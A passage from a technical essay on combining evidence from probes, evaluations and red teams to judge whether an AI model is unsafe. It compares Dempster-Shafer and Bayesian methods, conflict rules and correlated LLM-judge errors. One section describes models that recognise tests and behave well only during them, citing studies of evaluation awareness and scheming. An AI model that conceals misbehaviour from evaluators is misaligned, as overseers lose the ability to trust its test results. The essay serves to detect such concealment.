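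Shafer traces the arithmetic for combining sources that agree to a rule for concurrent witnesses that Bishop George Hooper published in 1699. Shafer also defines a weight of evidence, −log(1 − p), so that the weights of agreeing sources add. The weight is 2.08 for the probe alarm and 0.92 for the anomaly alarm, the same values used in the Chair-Varshney sum.

### Putting the base rate back

Bayes' rule gave a 13.9% probability that this model is unsafe. Dempster's rule has given a belief of 0.88 from the same four results. The base rate accounts for the whole difference. It can enter Dempster's rule as a fifth source, with 0.02 on "unsafe", 0.98 on "safe" and nothing on "cannot tell". Each of its two masses then meets the plausibility of the same hypothesis:

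Unsafe: 0.02 × 0.929 = 0.0186

Safe: 0.98 × 0.118 = 0.1153

0.0186 / (0.0186 + 0.1153) = 13.9%

Pearl shows that combining any mass function with a full set of prior probabilities gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, with the plausibilities serving as likelihoods. In the example, 0.929 divided by 0.118 is 7.9, the combined likelihood ratio.

The two methods therefore agree when given the same inputs. But a manager who reads "belief in unsafe: 0.88" will think the alarms are much stronger than they are. A Bayesian would have to assume that half of all such models are unsafe to get a similar figure (88.8%).

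Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, attributes the difference to what each method conditions on, since a belief function does not condition on parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. Betty's report shows how much this can change the result. Suppose that a tree falls on a given car on one day in 10,000, and that an unreliable witness reports such a fall on one day in 1,000, whether or not it happened. Over a million days, 900,000 of them with a reliable witness, reliable witnesses would report 90 falls and unreliable ones 100. Her report would then be true about 47% of the time, although 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. A report of a rare event is itself a reason to doubt the witness, but Shafer's 0.90 does not take this into account because he has no figures for it.

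Adding the base rate closes the interval, so belief and plausibility are both 13.9% and the uncommitted support no longer has any effect. Pearl points out that very different mass functions can lead to the same likelihoods, and asks where anyone uses the difference. Putting 0.889 of the probe's support on "unsafe" and 0.111 on "safe", with nothing uncommitted, would also give a likelihood ratio of 8. The interval for the probe alone would shrink from 0.125 to zero, but the final probability would be the same.

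If a reviewer is unsure of the base rate, leaving part of it uncommitted does not necessarily keep the final interval wide. For a rate between 0.5% and 5%, the natural choice is to assign 0.005 to "unsafe", 0.95 to "safe" and 0.045 to "cannot tell". Combining this with the four results gives a belief of 27.5% and a plausibility of 28.8%, whereas Bayes' rule gave 3.8% to 29.4% for the same range. Dempster's rule gives a narrow interval near the top of the Bayesian one because the uncommitted 0.045 mostly goes to "unsafe", which the alarms support. Pearl calls a similar effect the mystery of the vanished interval.

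Shafer would object that belief functions should never have been treated as bounds on probabilities. He chose the name "belief functions" to distinguish them from such bounds, and in 1992 he was disappointed to find people still arguing about it. His objection answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help a reviewer who is unsure of the base rate.

### From an interval to a decision

The 1976 book dealt with judging evidence and did not cover decisions. Shafer drafted a decision theory in 1982 and published it only in 2016, by which time others had proposed their own. The best-known proposal comes from Philippe Smets, a Belgian who had applied belief functions to medical diagnosis. Smets kept belief separate from betting. While evidence is coming in, uncommitted support stays uncommitted. When somebody has to act, each set's mass splits equally among its members, and the result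 is an ordinary probability. Smets called it pignistic, from the Latin *pignus*, a stake in a wager. With two hypotheses,

BetP(U) = m({U}) + m({U, S}) / 2

For the example this is 0.882 + 0.023, or 90.6%, and the reviewer compares it with the escalation threshold as before. A more cautious reviewer can use the plausibility instead, which means escalating whenever the evidence has not ruled out danger. Using the belief makes escalation less likely, because it counts only positive support for "unsafe".

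In the example all three figures are far above the 7.7% threshold that applies when a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm. They come apart when the evidence is thin or reassuring:

| Evidence | Belief in "unsafe" | Pignistic probability | Plausibility of "unsafe" | Bayes with a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| Clean evaluation, red team finds nothing | 0% | 19.7% | 39.5% | 0.8% |
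| All four sources clean | 0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| The example's four results | 88.2% | 90.6% | 92.9% | 13.9% |

In the second row, both tests came back clean, yet the pignistic probability and the plausibility are both high enough to require escalation. A company might want that policy for a new kind of model, where it trusts no base rate and insists on positive evidence of safety. But 19.7% makes little sense as an estimate of risk for a familiar kind of model.

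The pignistic figure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the hypotheses. If the list separates "exploitable" from "misaligned" and the uncommitted support covers all three possibilities, two-thirds of that support goes to the dangerous ones instead of half. The 19.7% then becomes 26.3% without any new evidence. Splitting the uncommitted support in proportion to the base rate avoids this, but it does not correct the omission of the base rate in the main example. Only 0.046 is left to split there, so the result is still 88.3%, and correcting it requires including the base rate in the combination itself.

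### The dispute over what belief means

Pearl, a computer scientist who had done much to develop Bayesian methods for AI, argued that a belief function measures the wrong quantity. On his reading, Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence proves A, which may be very different from the probability that A is true. An engineer repairing a faulty circuit needs to know how likely it is that a given component has failed. Choosing parts to replace by the probability that the evidence proves they have failed could mean replacing the wrong ones. A release decision is similar, because an unsafe model can cause harm whether or not anyone could have proved it unsafe.

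Shafer replied that Pearl assumed a probability that may not exist. Belief functions are for cases in which nobody can construct a convincing probability of A given the evidence, even if they would prefer to use one. He also objected that "provability" suggests a permanent link between evidence and conclusion. Betty's report, if reliable, proves that a tree fell on the car on this one occasion. Listening to such witnesses throughout life would not prove 90% of the time that a tree had fallen on the car, because most of them would be talking about something else.

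Shafer's first reply is somewhat persuasive for AI, where the base rate is mostly opinion. But a company that declines to estimate the chance of danger must still decide whether to release the model, and the reply does not settle that decision.

Pearl's other well-known objection is that Dempster-Shafer beliefs can break a rule he holds they should follow, which is that a belief that would end up at the same value whatever one learned should already have that value. In his example, Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. If Peter is right, Paul wins $1,000. Paul's chance of winning is one half, but his Dempster-Shafer belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails would by itself prove that he wins. Learning the filling would raise his belief to one half, whether it was ham or turkey. People who acted on such beliefs would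 pay for information that could not help them. A safety team that did so might commission an expensive test even though every possible result would lead to the same action.

Shafer found the principle unconvincing as a general rule, and noted that reasoning with ranges of probabilities violates it too. He thought it appealing only where a protocol fixes in advance what one might learn. Planned evaluations have such a protocol, because the testers know beforehand that the model will either pass or fail. Pearl's objection therefore applies to much of what an AI developer does. Shafer's approach is better suited to evidence that nobody planned for, such as a strange entry in a log or a complaint from one user. In his favourite application, he used evidence of this kind from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours to work out which of two rooms in his Kansas farmhouse was the original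 building.

Pearl proves that no belief function can faithfully represent the situation that makes the theory attractive, in which testers can estimate error rates but not the base rate. Practitioners usually encode each conditional rule as a separate mass function, which can give badly wrong results. For example, given the rules "if A then B, with certainty 0.9" and "if not A then B, with certainty 0.7", belief in B should be at least 0.7 whether or not A holds, but the usual encoding gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Adding finer categories can lower the figure further. The worked example avoids this problem by encoding only the results that came in, after using Bayesian likelihoods to set their strength.

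The theory still requires independent evidence. Dempster's rule applies to "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and critics complained that it offers no formal test of whether two bodies are distinct. Shafer answered that Bayesians make the same intuitive judgement when they choose a probability model. This seems right, so neither method prevents evidence from being counted twice. If a team entered the same probe alarm as two sources, the support for "unsafe" would rise from 0.875 to 0.984.

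The two sides never fully agreed. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl still wanted extensive experimental and theoretical studies before anyone could apply the theory safely. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) presents this partly as a disagreement about the burden of proof, since Pearl thought probability theory was enough unless an alternative was clearly better. In a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl wrote that reading belief as the "probability of necessity" had settled his difficulties with the theory and shown him which applications suited it.

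He had already suggested one modest use. When people say they are 50% sure of something, they usually mean that they have some support for it, not that the chances are even. A mass of 0.5 represents this, and Pearl's conversion turns it into a likelihood ratio of 2. A red-team member who feels "40% sure" of having found a real weakness could report a mass of 0.4, which an analyst would enter into Bayes' rule as a ratio of 1.67.

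### Evidential methods in AI research

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory's separation of conflict from ignorance to detect errors in models that answer questions about images. Before the model chooses each token, its final layer combines internal features into a score for every possible token. The method treats each feature as a piece of evidence for or against each possible token, with a weight e that it converts into a mass of 1 − exp(−e), which is Shafer's formula in reverse. Dempster's rule then combines the pieces. The conflict score measures how far the supporting evidence contradicts the opposing evidence, and the ignorance score measures how much support remains uncommitted. Each score is averaged over all the tokens in the answer.

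The researchers tested this on four open models, with images and questions meant to provoke four kinds of failure. The figures are AUROC, averaged over the models:

| Kind of failure | Conflict score | Ignorance score | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Images altered to fool the model | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
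| Inputs unlike the training data | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |

Across all four kinds, the conflict score averaged 0.812 and the ignorance score 0.783, compared with 0.707 for the best single competitor. The ignorance score did best on unfamiliar inputs, where a model can be expected to lack relevant information, while the conflict score was better at detecting hallucinations. Both scores added less than 5 milliseconds to an answer that took about 100 milliseconds.

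The results for misuse are much weaker. On jailbreaks, the conflict score beat the best alternative by only 0.005. On Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four models, it scored 0.535, barely better than guessing, while a detector designed for jailbreaks scored 0.842. Huang and colleagues took all their evidence from a single model's internal features, so their method is closer to a new kind of probe than to a way of combining a probe with a red-team report. They scored individual answers and did not try to judge the risk of a whole model.

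Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, identify a person's emotion from combinations of speech, text, video and bodily signals. A separate network for each source assigns masses to the possible emotions and to "cannot tell", and Dempster's rule merges them. On recordings with sound and text, accuracy was 84.3%, against 81.7% for the best competing system. The average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy was 0.042, against 0.153 for a standard network.

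The system also keeps the conflict between sources as a warning signal. Sending the 20% of cases with the most conflict to a human reviewer would have caught 80% of the errors. An AI developer could likewise use K to decide which cases people should read, even if it calculated the probability with Bayes' rule. Nobody has shown that this would work as well for AI risk, where labelled examples are scarce.

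Usama and Jung also prove that their fusion matches Bayes' rule if the sources are conditionally independent given the true emotion, each source's stated probabilities are accurate, every emotion is equally likely beforehand, and almost no support remains on "cannot tell". When the emotions start out equally likely, each source's probabilities are proportional to its likelihoods, so multiplying them and rescaling is Bayes' rule. For example, if one source gives two emotions 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the fusion correctly gives each emotion 50%.

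The condition that outcomes are equally common is the one most likely to fail when judging whether a model is dangerous, because with two hypotheses it requires half of all models to be unsafe. Suppose instead that 2% are unsafe, and that the probe's alarm gives a probability of 14.0% and the anomaly detector's alarm gives 4.9%, both accurate and both already including this base rate. Multiplying and rescaling these probabilities would count the base rate twice and give 0.8%, which is lower than either one alone. The correct answer is 29%. Sources should therefore report likelihood ratios, or masses that exclude the base rate, and whoever combines them should add the base rate once.

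## What to do when sources contradict each other

### Zadeh's two doctors

A patient with neurological symptoms sees two doctors. The first puts the probability of meningitis at 0.99 and of a brain tumour at 0.01. The second puts concussion at 0.99 and a tumour at 0.01. Lotfi Zadeh used this case to attack Dempster's rule, and Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, call it a compelling example of an erroneous result. The two opinions give four products:

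| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | Contradiction: 0.9801 | Contradiction: 0.0099 |
| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | Contradiction: 0.0099 | Tumour: 0.0001 |

The conflict mass K is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumour that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour 0.3, or one in a million.

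Bayes' rule also gives the tumour a probability of 100% if the three diseases were equally likely beforehand and the doctors relied on independent evidence. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities gives 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for the tumour. Only the tumour's product is above zero, so it becomes 100% when the products are rescaled to add up to 1. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), an Australian defence report, also notes that Bayesian fusion gives a similar result when the prior information isn't carefully defined.

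The first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero and the second gave meningitis a probability of zero, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. The same arithmetic would make sense for two friends looking for a film they are both willing to see, but doctors who leave a diagnosis off their list rarely mean that it is impossible. If each had moved 0.01 from their favourite diagnosis to the other doctor's, Bayes' rule would give meningitis and concussion 49.7% each and the tumour 0.5%. If each had moved only 0.0001, the tumour would get 34%. The conclusion depends on a number so small that neither doctor would have bothered to state it. Statisticians avoid the extreme case with Cromwell's rule, which is never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that could turn out otherwise.

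Rolf Haenni made the best-known defence of Dempster's rule in 2005, arguing that the fault lay in Zadeh's model of the situation. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R statistics package dst, builds on this by treating the doctors as choosing from different lists, one without concussion and the other without meningitis. If the patient's disease is one that either doctor named, the plausibility of a tumour falls to 0.02, while meningitis and concussion stay at 0.99 each. *DSmT*, a paper by supporters of a rival theory, correctly objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open, but his defence was that the original needed modifying.

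Zeros can also distort the combined judgement without producing an obviously strange result. Dezert, Tchamova and Han describe a class of cases in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* in which one source has no effect. In an AI assessment, a red team might put 0.6 on "exploitable" and 0.4 on "exploitable or misaligned", leaving nothing on "safe" or "cannot tell". An evaluation then puts 0.9 on "safe" and 0.1 on "cannot tell". Dempster's rule returns the red team's figures unchanged, as if nobody had run the evaluation. Reviewers should therefore keep some weight on "cannot tell" for every source, including the ones they trust most.

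### Where each rule puts the conflict

Other researchers kept the inputs and changed the rule. Their proposals begin with the same products and differ in what they do with K.

Ronald Yager's rule adds K to "cannot tell", on the view that a contradiction leaves the analyst more ignorant. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each contradictory product to the hypotheses in dispute, so 0.9801 goes to "meningitis or concussion". Their rule assumes that at least one of the two doctors is right. Philippe Smets left K on the empty set and read it as possible support for an unlisted hypothesis, which is the open-world reading.

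Proportional conflict redistribution returns each contradictory product to the hypotheses that caused it. If one source puts a on X and the other puts b on an incompatible Y, their product ab splits in the ratio a to b:

X receives a²b / (a + b), and Y receives ab² / (a + b)

Applied to Zadeh's figures, the rules give:

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
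| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "cannot tell" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on the other pairs |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "none of these" |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |

*Tracking object's type changes with fuzzy based fusion rule* (2009) states that proportional redistribution is mathematically better than Dempster's rule because it gives conflict back only to the hypotheses involved. This property does not show that its answers are more often right. To find physical evidence, Dezert and his co-authors built a circuit with three lamps and two branches, and set the current in each branch to match one doctor's opinion. One doctor gave 0.90 to meningitis, the other gave 0.90 to concussion, and both gave 0.10 to a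 tumour. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps each carried 45% of the current and the tumour lamp carried 10%. They concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents from parallel branches add up, so the circuit was bound to reproduce an average of the two opinions and cannot show which disease a patient has.

The running example has only two hypotheses, "unsafe" and "safe", so Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same result as Yager's. The last column adds the 2% base rate by Dempster's rule, as before:

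| Rule | Unsafe | Safe | Cannot tell | Neither | Probability of "unsafe" with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.882 | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Smets | 0.375 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.575 | 13.9% |
| Yager | 0.375 | 0.030 | 0.595 | 0 | 3.1% |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.726 | 0.254 | 0.020 | 0 | 5.3% |

Yager's rule widens the interval for "unsafe" from 0.882–0.929 to 0.375–0.970. The wider interval can lead to opposite decisions, even though it seems to report the disagreement more honestly. A manager who acts on plausibility sees 97% and escalates, while one who adds the base rate gets 3.1%, well below the 7.7% threshold, and does not. The 3.1% is so low because support for "cannot tell" counts equally for both hypotheses, which weakens the effect of the alarms. If the error rates in the example are right and the sources are conditionally independent, the correct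 answer is 13.9% and the lower figures are mistakes.

Yager's rule also lowers support for a conclusion when the sources mostly agree on it. In one of the Australian report's cases, two sensors favour the same friendly craft, with masses of 0.7 and 0.6. Dempster's rule raises the support to 0.91, while Yager's lowers it to 0.42 and assigns 0.54 to "cannot tell", because the sensors spread their remaining support over different craft.

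The order in which sources are combined also affects the result. The table applies Yager's rule to all four sources at once. Adding them one at a time, and moving the conflict to "cannot tell" after each step, gives an interval of 0.496 to 0.911 from the same evidence. Sentz and Ferson explain that Yager's solution is to keep the conflict separate until all the sources have been combined. The results of proportional redistribution also depend on the order. The figures above combine the two alarms into one result and the two clean results into another, then combine those two.

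Another option is to keep Dempster's rule or Bayes' rule and treat a high K as a warning. However, K can be high even when the sources agree. Suppose a source puts 0.6 on "unsafe", 0.3 on "safe" and 0.1 on "cannot tell". Two identical reports like this have a K of 0.36, and four have a K of 0.73. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) corrects for this by measuring how much the reports differ and retaining conflict only to that extent. The K of 0.575 in the running example needs no such correction, because each source there supports only one hypothesis and so cannot conflict with a copy of itself. Analysts must still decide how much conflict is too much, and *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* criticises them for usually choosing the cut-off somewhat arbitrarily.

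### Trusting one source less

Someone who doubts the probe can discount it. Discounting multiplies a source's support for each hypothesis by t, the trust placed in that source from 0 to 1, and moves the rest to "cannot tell". Halving trust in the probe cuts its support for "unsafe" from 0.875 to 0.4375 and the corresponding likelihood ratio from 8 to 1.78. The final probability drops from 13.9% to 3.5%, and the company no longer escalates. A much smaller discount would also change the decision, since any trust below about 87% brings the result under the threshold.

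Half-trust sounds neutral, but it contains an assumption about how a broken probe behaves. A Bayesian would say that the probe has an even chance of being broken, and that a broken one raises alarms equally often for safe and unsafe models. The discounted ratio of 1.78 is correct only if that alarm rate is 80%, the rate at which a working probe flags unsafe models:

(0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 1.78

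If a broken probe raises alarms only 10% of the time, the ratio is 4.5 and the final probability is 8.3%, so the company should escalate after all. If a broken probe never raises alarms, any alarm proves that the probe is working, and the ratio stays at 8. Engineers should therefore ask whether their probe tends to fail by raising too many alarms or too few before they discount an alarm.

They also need a value for t, the trust placed in a source. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, recommends learning it from past errors where records exist, and otherwise proposes estimating it from how far the source lies from the others. With two hypotheses, "unsafe" and "safe", the distance between two sources is the square root of half the sum of the squared differences in their support for each hypothesis. A source's conflict, C, is its average distance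 from the other three, and in the simplest version of his formula t is 1 − C.

In the running example, this gives the probe a trust of 0.49 and the other three sources about 0.60 each. The probe gets the largest discount because its result was the strongest. Applying all four discounts gives a final probability of 3.2%. A version of the formula with smaller discounts, which Martin also plots, gives 7.3%, still just below the threshold.

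Giving a source less weight whenever it disagrees with the majority is risky, because that source may be right. Lefèvre and Elouedi describe a case in which an obstacle blocks several sensors' view of a target, while one sensor in a different position has a clear view. That sensor disagrees with the majority just as a faulty one would. A probe that reads activations is also in a different position from an evaluation that measures only behaviour, which is partly why developers use it. Discounting the probe whenever it disagrees would remove its main advantage.

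### Averaging opinions and outvoting faulty sensors

Contradictions also arise between people who have read the same file. Suppose that one reviewer puts the probability that a model is unsafe at 1% and another at 40%. A linear opinion pool takes the weighted average of the probabilities, and a logarithmic pool takes the weighted average of the log odds:

linear: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

logarithmic: log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

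With equal weights, the linear pool gives 20.5% and the logarithmic pool 7.6%. The company would escalate on the first figure, but the second falls just below its threshold.

The logarithmic pool gives great weight to anyone who is nearly certain. A reviewer who says 0% fixes the result at 0%, and with Zadeh's doctors the pool again makes the tumour certain. The linear pool lets no single reviewer fix the result, but its answer depends on whether reviewers update on new evidence before or after averaging. If both reviewers learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 8, updating separately and then averaging gives 45.8%, while averaging first and then updating gives 67.4%. The logarithmic pool gives 39.6% in either order. It is the better choice for reviewers who will keep receiving evidence, provided that no one may answer 0% or 100%. The linear pool is safer if the main worry is a single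 overconfident reviewer.

Neither pool suits the four sources in the running example. Combining each source separately with the base rate gives probabilities of 14.0%, 1.3%, 4.9% and 1.3%, which average 5.4%, but the correct figure is 13.9%. Averaging fails here because the results are four separate pieces of evidence, not four opinions about the same evidence.

When sources measure the same quantity, we can limit the effect of faulty ones without knowing which they are. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Keith Marzullo, 1990) gives the conditions. Each of n sensors reports an interval, and a sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most f sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The combined estimate runs from the lowest point covered by at least n − f intervals to the highest.

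At least n − f intervals cover the lowest point of the combined estimate and at least n − f cover the highest, so at least n − 2f must cover both. If fewer than half the sensors are faulty, at least one interval covers both points, so the estimate is no wider than that interval. But that interval might come from a faulty sensor and be very wide. If fewer than a third are faulty, n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of the intervals covering both points is correct, and the estimate is no wider than that interval.

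Suppose that four teams estimate how often a model disobeys a restriction, and report 1–4%, 2–5%, 3–6% and 8–12%. Allowing for one faulty team, the combined estimate is 3–4%, the only range that three teams share. With two teams in flat contradiction, the method can do nothing, because one fault is already half of them. (Aircraft designers use similar votes among redundant sensors.)

A probe alarm and a clean evaluation do not estimate the same quantity, so Marzullo's method cannot resolve the contradiction in the running example. It is more useful for repeated measurements, such as several laboratories running the same test. Even then, f, the assumed limit on the number of faulty sources, has to allow for faults that the sources share. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all the laboratories could be wrong at once.

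### A missing hypothesis

All of these remedies treat the contradiction as a defect in the sources. Under Smets's open-world reading, the sources may instead be right and the list of hypotheses incomplete. In the Australian report's military example, if the analyst treats an incomplete list of possible craft as complete, the system may label a friendly craft hostile, and its own side may fire on it.

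"Safe" and "unsafe" cover every model between them, so nothing lies outside the list in the running example. But "unsafe" may lump together models that would respond very differently to the same tests. Split the 2% equally between models that misbehave openly, of which 25% pass the evaluation, and models that recognise tests and behave well during them, of which 95% pass. The average is 60%, the figure used all along, so the final probability is still 13.9%. The clean result does, however, change which kind of danger is likely:

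| | Before the evaluation | Chance of passing | After a clean evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves openly | 1% | 25% | 0.27% |
| Recognises tests | 1% | 95% | 1.01% |
| Safe | 98% | 95% | 98.73% |

With the alarms and the red team's report included, the 13.9% probability that the model is unsafe consists of 11.0% that it recognises tests, about 79% of the total, and 2.9% that it misbehaves openly. A model that recognises tests passes the evaluation as often as a safe one, so the clean result is no evidence against test recognition. A probe alarm and a clean evaluation therefore barely contradict each other, because we would expect both from a model that hides its behaviour.

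The split also reduces the value of further testing. A manager who treats each new evaluation as independent, with 60% of unsafe models passing each time, would see the probability that the model is unsafe fall to 6.0% after three clean evaluations and would stop worrying. If the unsafe models are of two kinds, three clean evaluations leave that probability at 11.5%. No number of further passes could take it below 11.3%, because they rule out only the models that misbehave openly.

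The figures in this split are invented, but models do often recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, covering both evaluations and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and people did better on agent tasks than on chats.

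Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. Its experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour and that unawareness increased it. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, however, agents behaved worse in evaluations than in real use, which makes the effect of recognising a test less clear.

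Concealment should therefore be one of the hypotheses, but nobody knows how probable it is. If only one unsafe model in ten recognised tests, an unsafe model with a clean evaluation would have a 30% chance of being one that recognises tests, instead of 79%.

### Finding out why the sources disagree

If a probe raises an alarm but an evaluation finds no problem, one of the two could be faulty, they could have measured different things, or the model could be concealing something. A developer can test each explanation by checking what it predicts.

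A faulty source should also make mistakes on cases where the answer is known. Engineers can run the probe on old transcripts that people have labelled and compare its error rates with those on file. They should include transcripts of the same length, language and type as the one that triggered it, since Lefèvre and Elouedi count a sensor working outside its range among the causes of false disagreement. If the probe now flags 40% of such harmless transcripts instead of 10%, its likelihood ratio is at most 2.5, and the final probability in the example is at most 4.8%. Engineers should also run the evaluation on a model deliberately built to fail it. If that model passes, the evaluation is faulty.

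Reviewers can check whether the sources measured different things by writing down which version of the model each one examined, on what tasks, with which tools and over what period. In the coding job described at the start, the probe read a long session with real files, while the evaluations may have used short exercises. The developer can then run the evaluation again on a copy of that session. If the model fails, both original results were correct and did not contradict each other. Martin advises against combining sources that did not observe the same thing. In that case, the reviewers should report two findings, one for short exercises and one for long sessions.

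If a model is concealing bad behaviour during tests, its behaviour should change when the signs of a test disappear. The developer can check this by keeping the task the same and varying only the clues, for example by replacing invented company names and tidy folders with material from real use. A change alone does not prove concealment, because Hsu and Arnesen's agents also responded to incorrect descriptions of what a test was for. The behaviour has to get worse when the model has less reason to suspect a test, and this has to happen again on new tasks.

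One good test of this kind can be more informative than a long series of ordinary ones. Suppose a disguised evaluation catches unsafe models that recognise ordinary tests at the same rate as those that misbehave openly, so that 25% of all unsafe models and 95% of safe ones pass it. A pass would lower the probability that the model in the example is unsafe from 13.9% to 4.1%, and a failure would raise it to 71%. Those figures depend on the disguise working, so the developer should first check whether the model can tell the test from real use.

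## How often AI evaluators make the same mistakes

When a probe, an evaluation and a red team all find nothing wrong with a model, most reviewers will stop investigating because the results don't conflict. This is reasonable only if the three would not all miss the same flaw. Bayes' rule, in the simple form used so far, assumes conditional independence, and Dempster's rule needs much the same assumption. In 2026 several groups measured how far AI evaluators depart from conditional independence. Most of these groups studied panels of judges, which are language models used as text classifiers.

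### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, where 0 means that two judges' errors coincide only by chance and 1 means that they always coincide.

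A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys turns this average, φ, into an effective number of votes for k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of k judges has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives n. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so even a hundred judges as similar as these would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

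The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying that member would have required labelled data. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. With independent errors, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on.

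Some sentences are hard for everyone, which would produce shared errors even among judges with nothing else in common. Kohli tested this by grouping the sentence pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed, then simulating independent votes within each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with finer groups. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The three most similar pairs of judges each came from two different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset.

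A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) to check product data for Amazon. The average error correlation was 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes, yet no single judge beat the panel. An expert rechecked 100 of the unanimous labels and overturned none, which by the rule of three puts their error rate below about 3%. The comparison with single judges somewhat favours the panel, because most labels entered the answer key without human review when the panel agreed with them. The task was also easier than Kohli's, because a listing usually makes clear whether a laptop stand is silver, while Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Effective votes measure how much the judges duplicate one another, and two or three may be enough for an easy question.

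### What counts as a vote

The effective number also depends on what the panel is supposed to get right. Suppose that 60% of people give a sentence one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the second label and a judge that picks the third are both simply wrong on a right-or-wrong score, even though they made different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of task as Kohli, and another 32 on toxic comments, and counted votes in three ways:

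| What the count is based on | Three sentence tasks | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | 1.97 to 2.23 | 1.68 |
| How closely the panel's votes match the spread of human labels | 2.30 to 3.75 | 1.49 |
| How varied the judges' errors are | 4.24 to 6.50 | 2.84 |

For the last two rows, Li and colleagues asked how many randomly chosen people would match the spread as closely as the judges do, or show as much variety. The rows differ because varied errors can still average out to the wrong answer if each judge is far off. Escalation is a yes-or-no decision, so the best guide to it is the top row, where 32 judges are equivalent to about two.

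Variety is more useful for choosing the members of a panel. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven judges. The panel of the most accurate judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members raised the variety of errors by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the replacements ranked 15th or lower individually. A developer adding a source should therefore consider which errors it would catch that existing sources miss, as well as how accurate it is alone.

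### When two evaluators accept the same false claim

These panels read only text, and one might expect probes to make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea for pairs of models that judge the same claims. They call it false agreement when both evaluators accept a claim that is false. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

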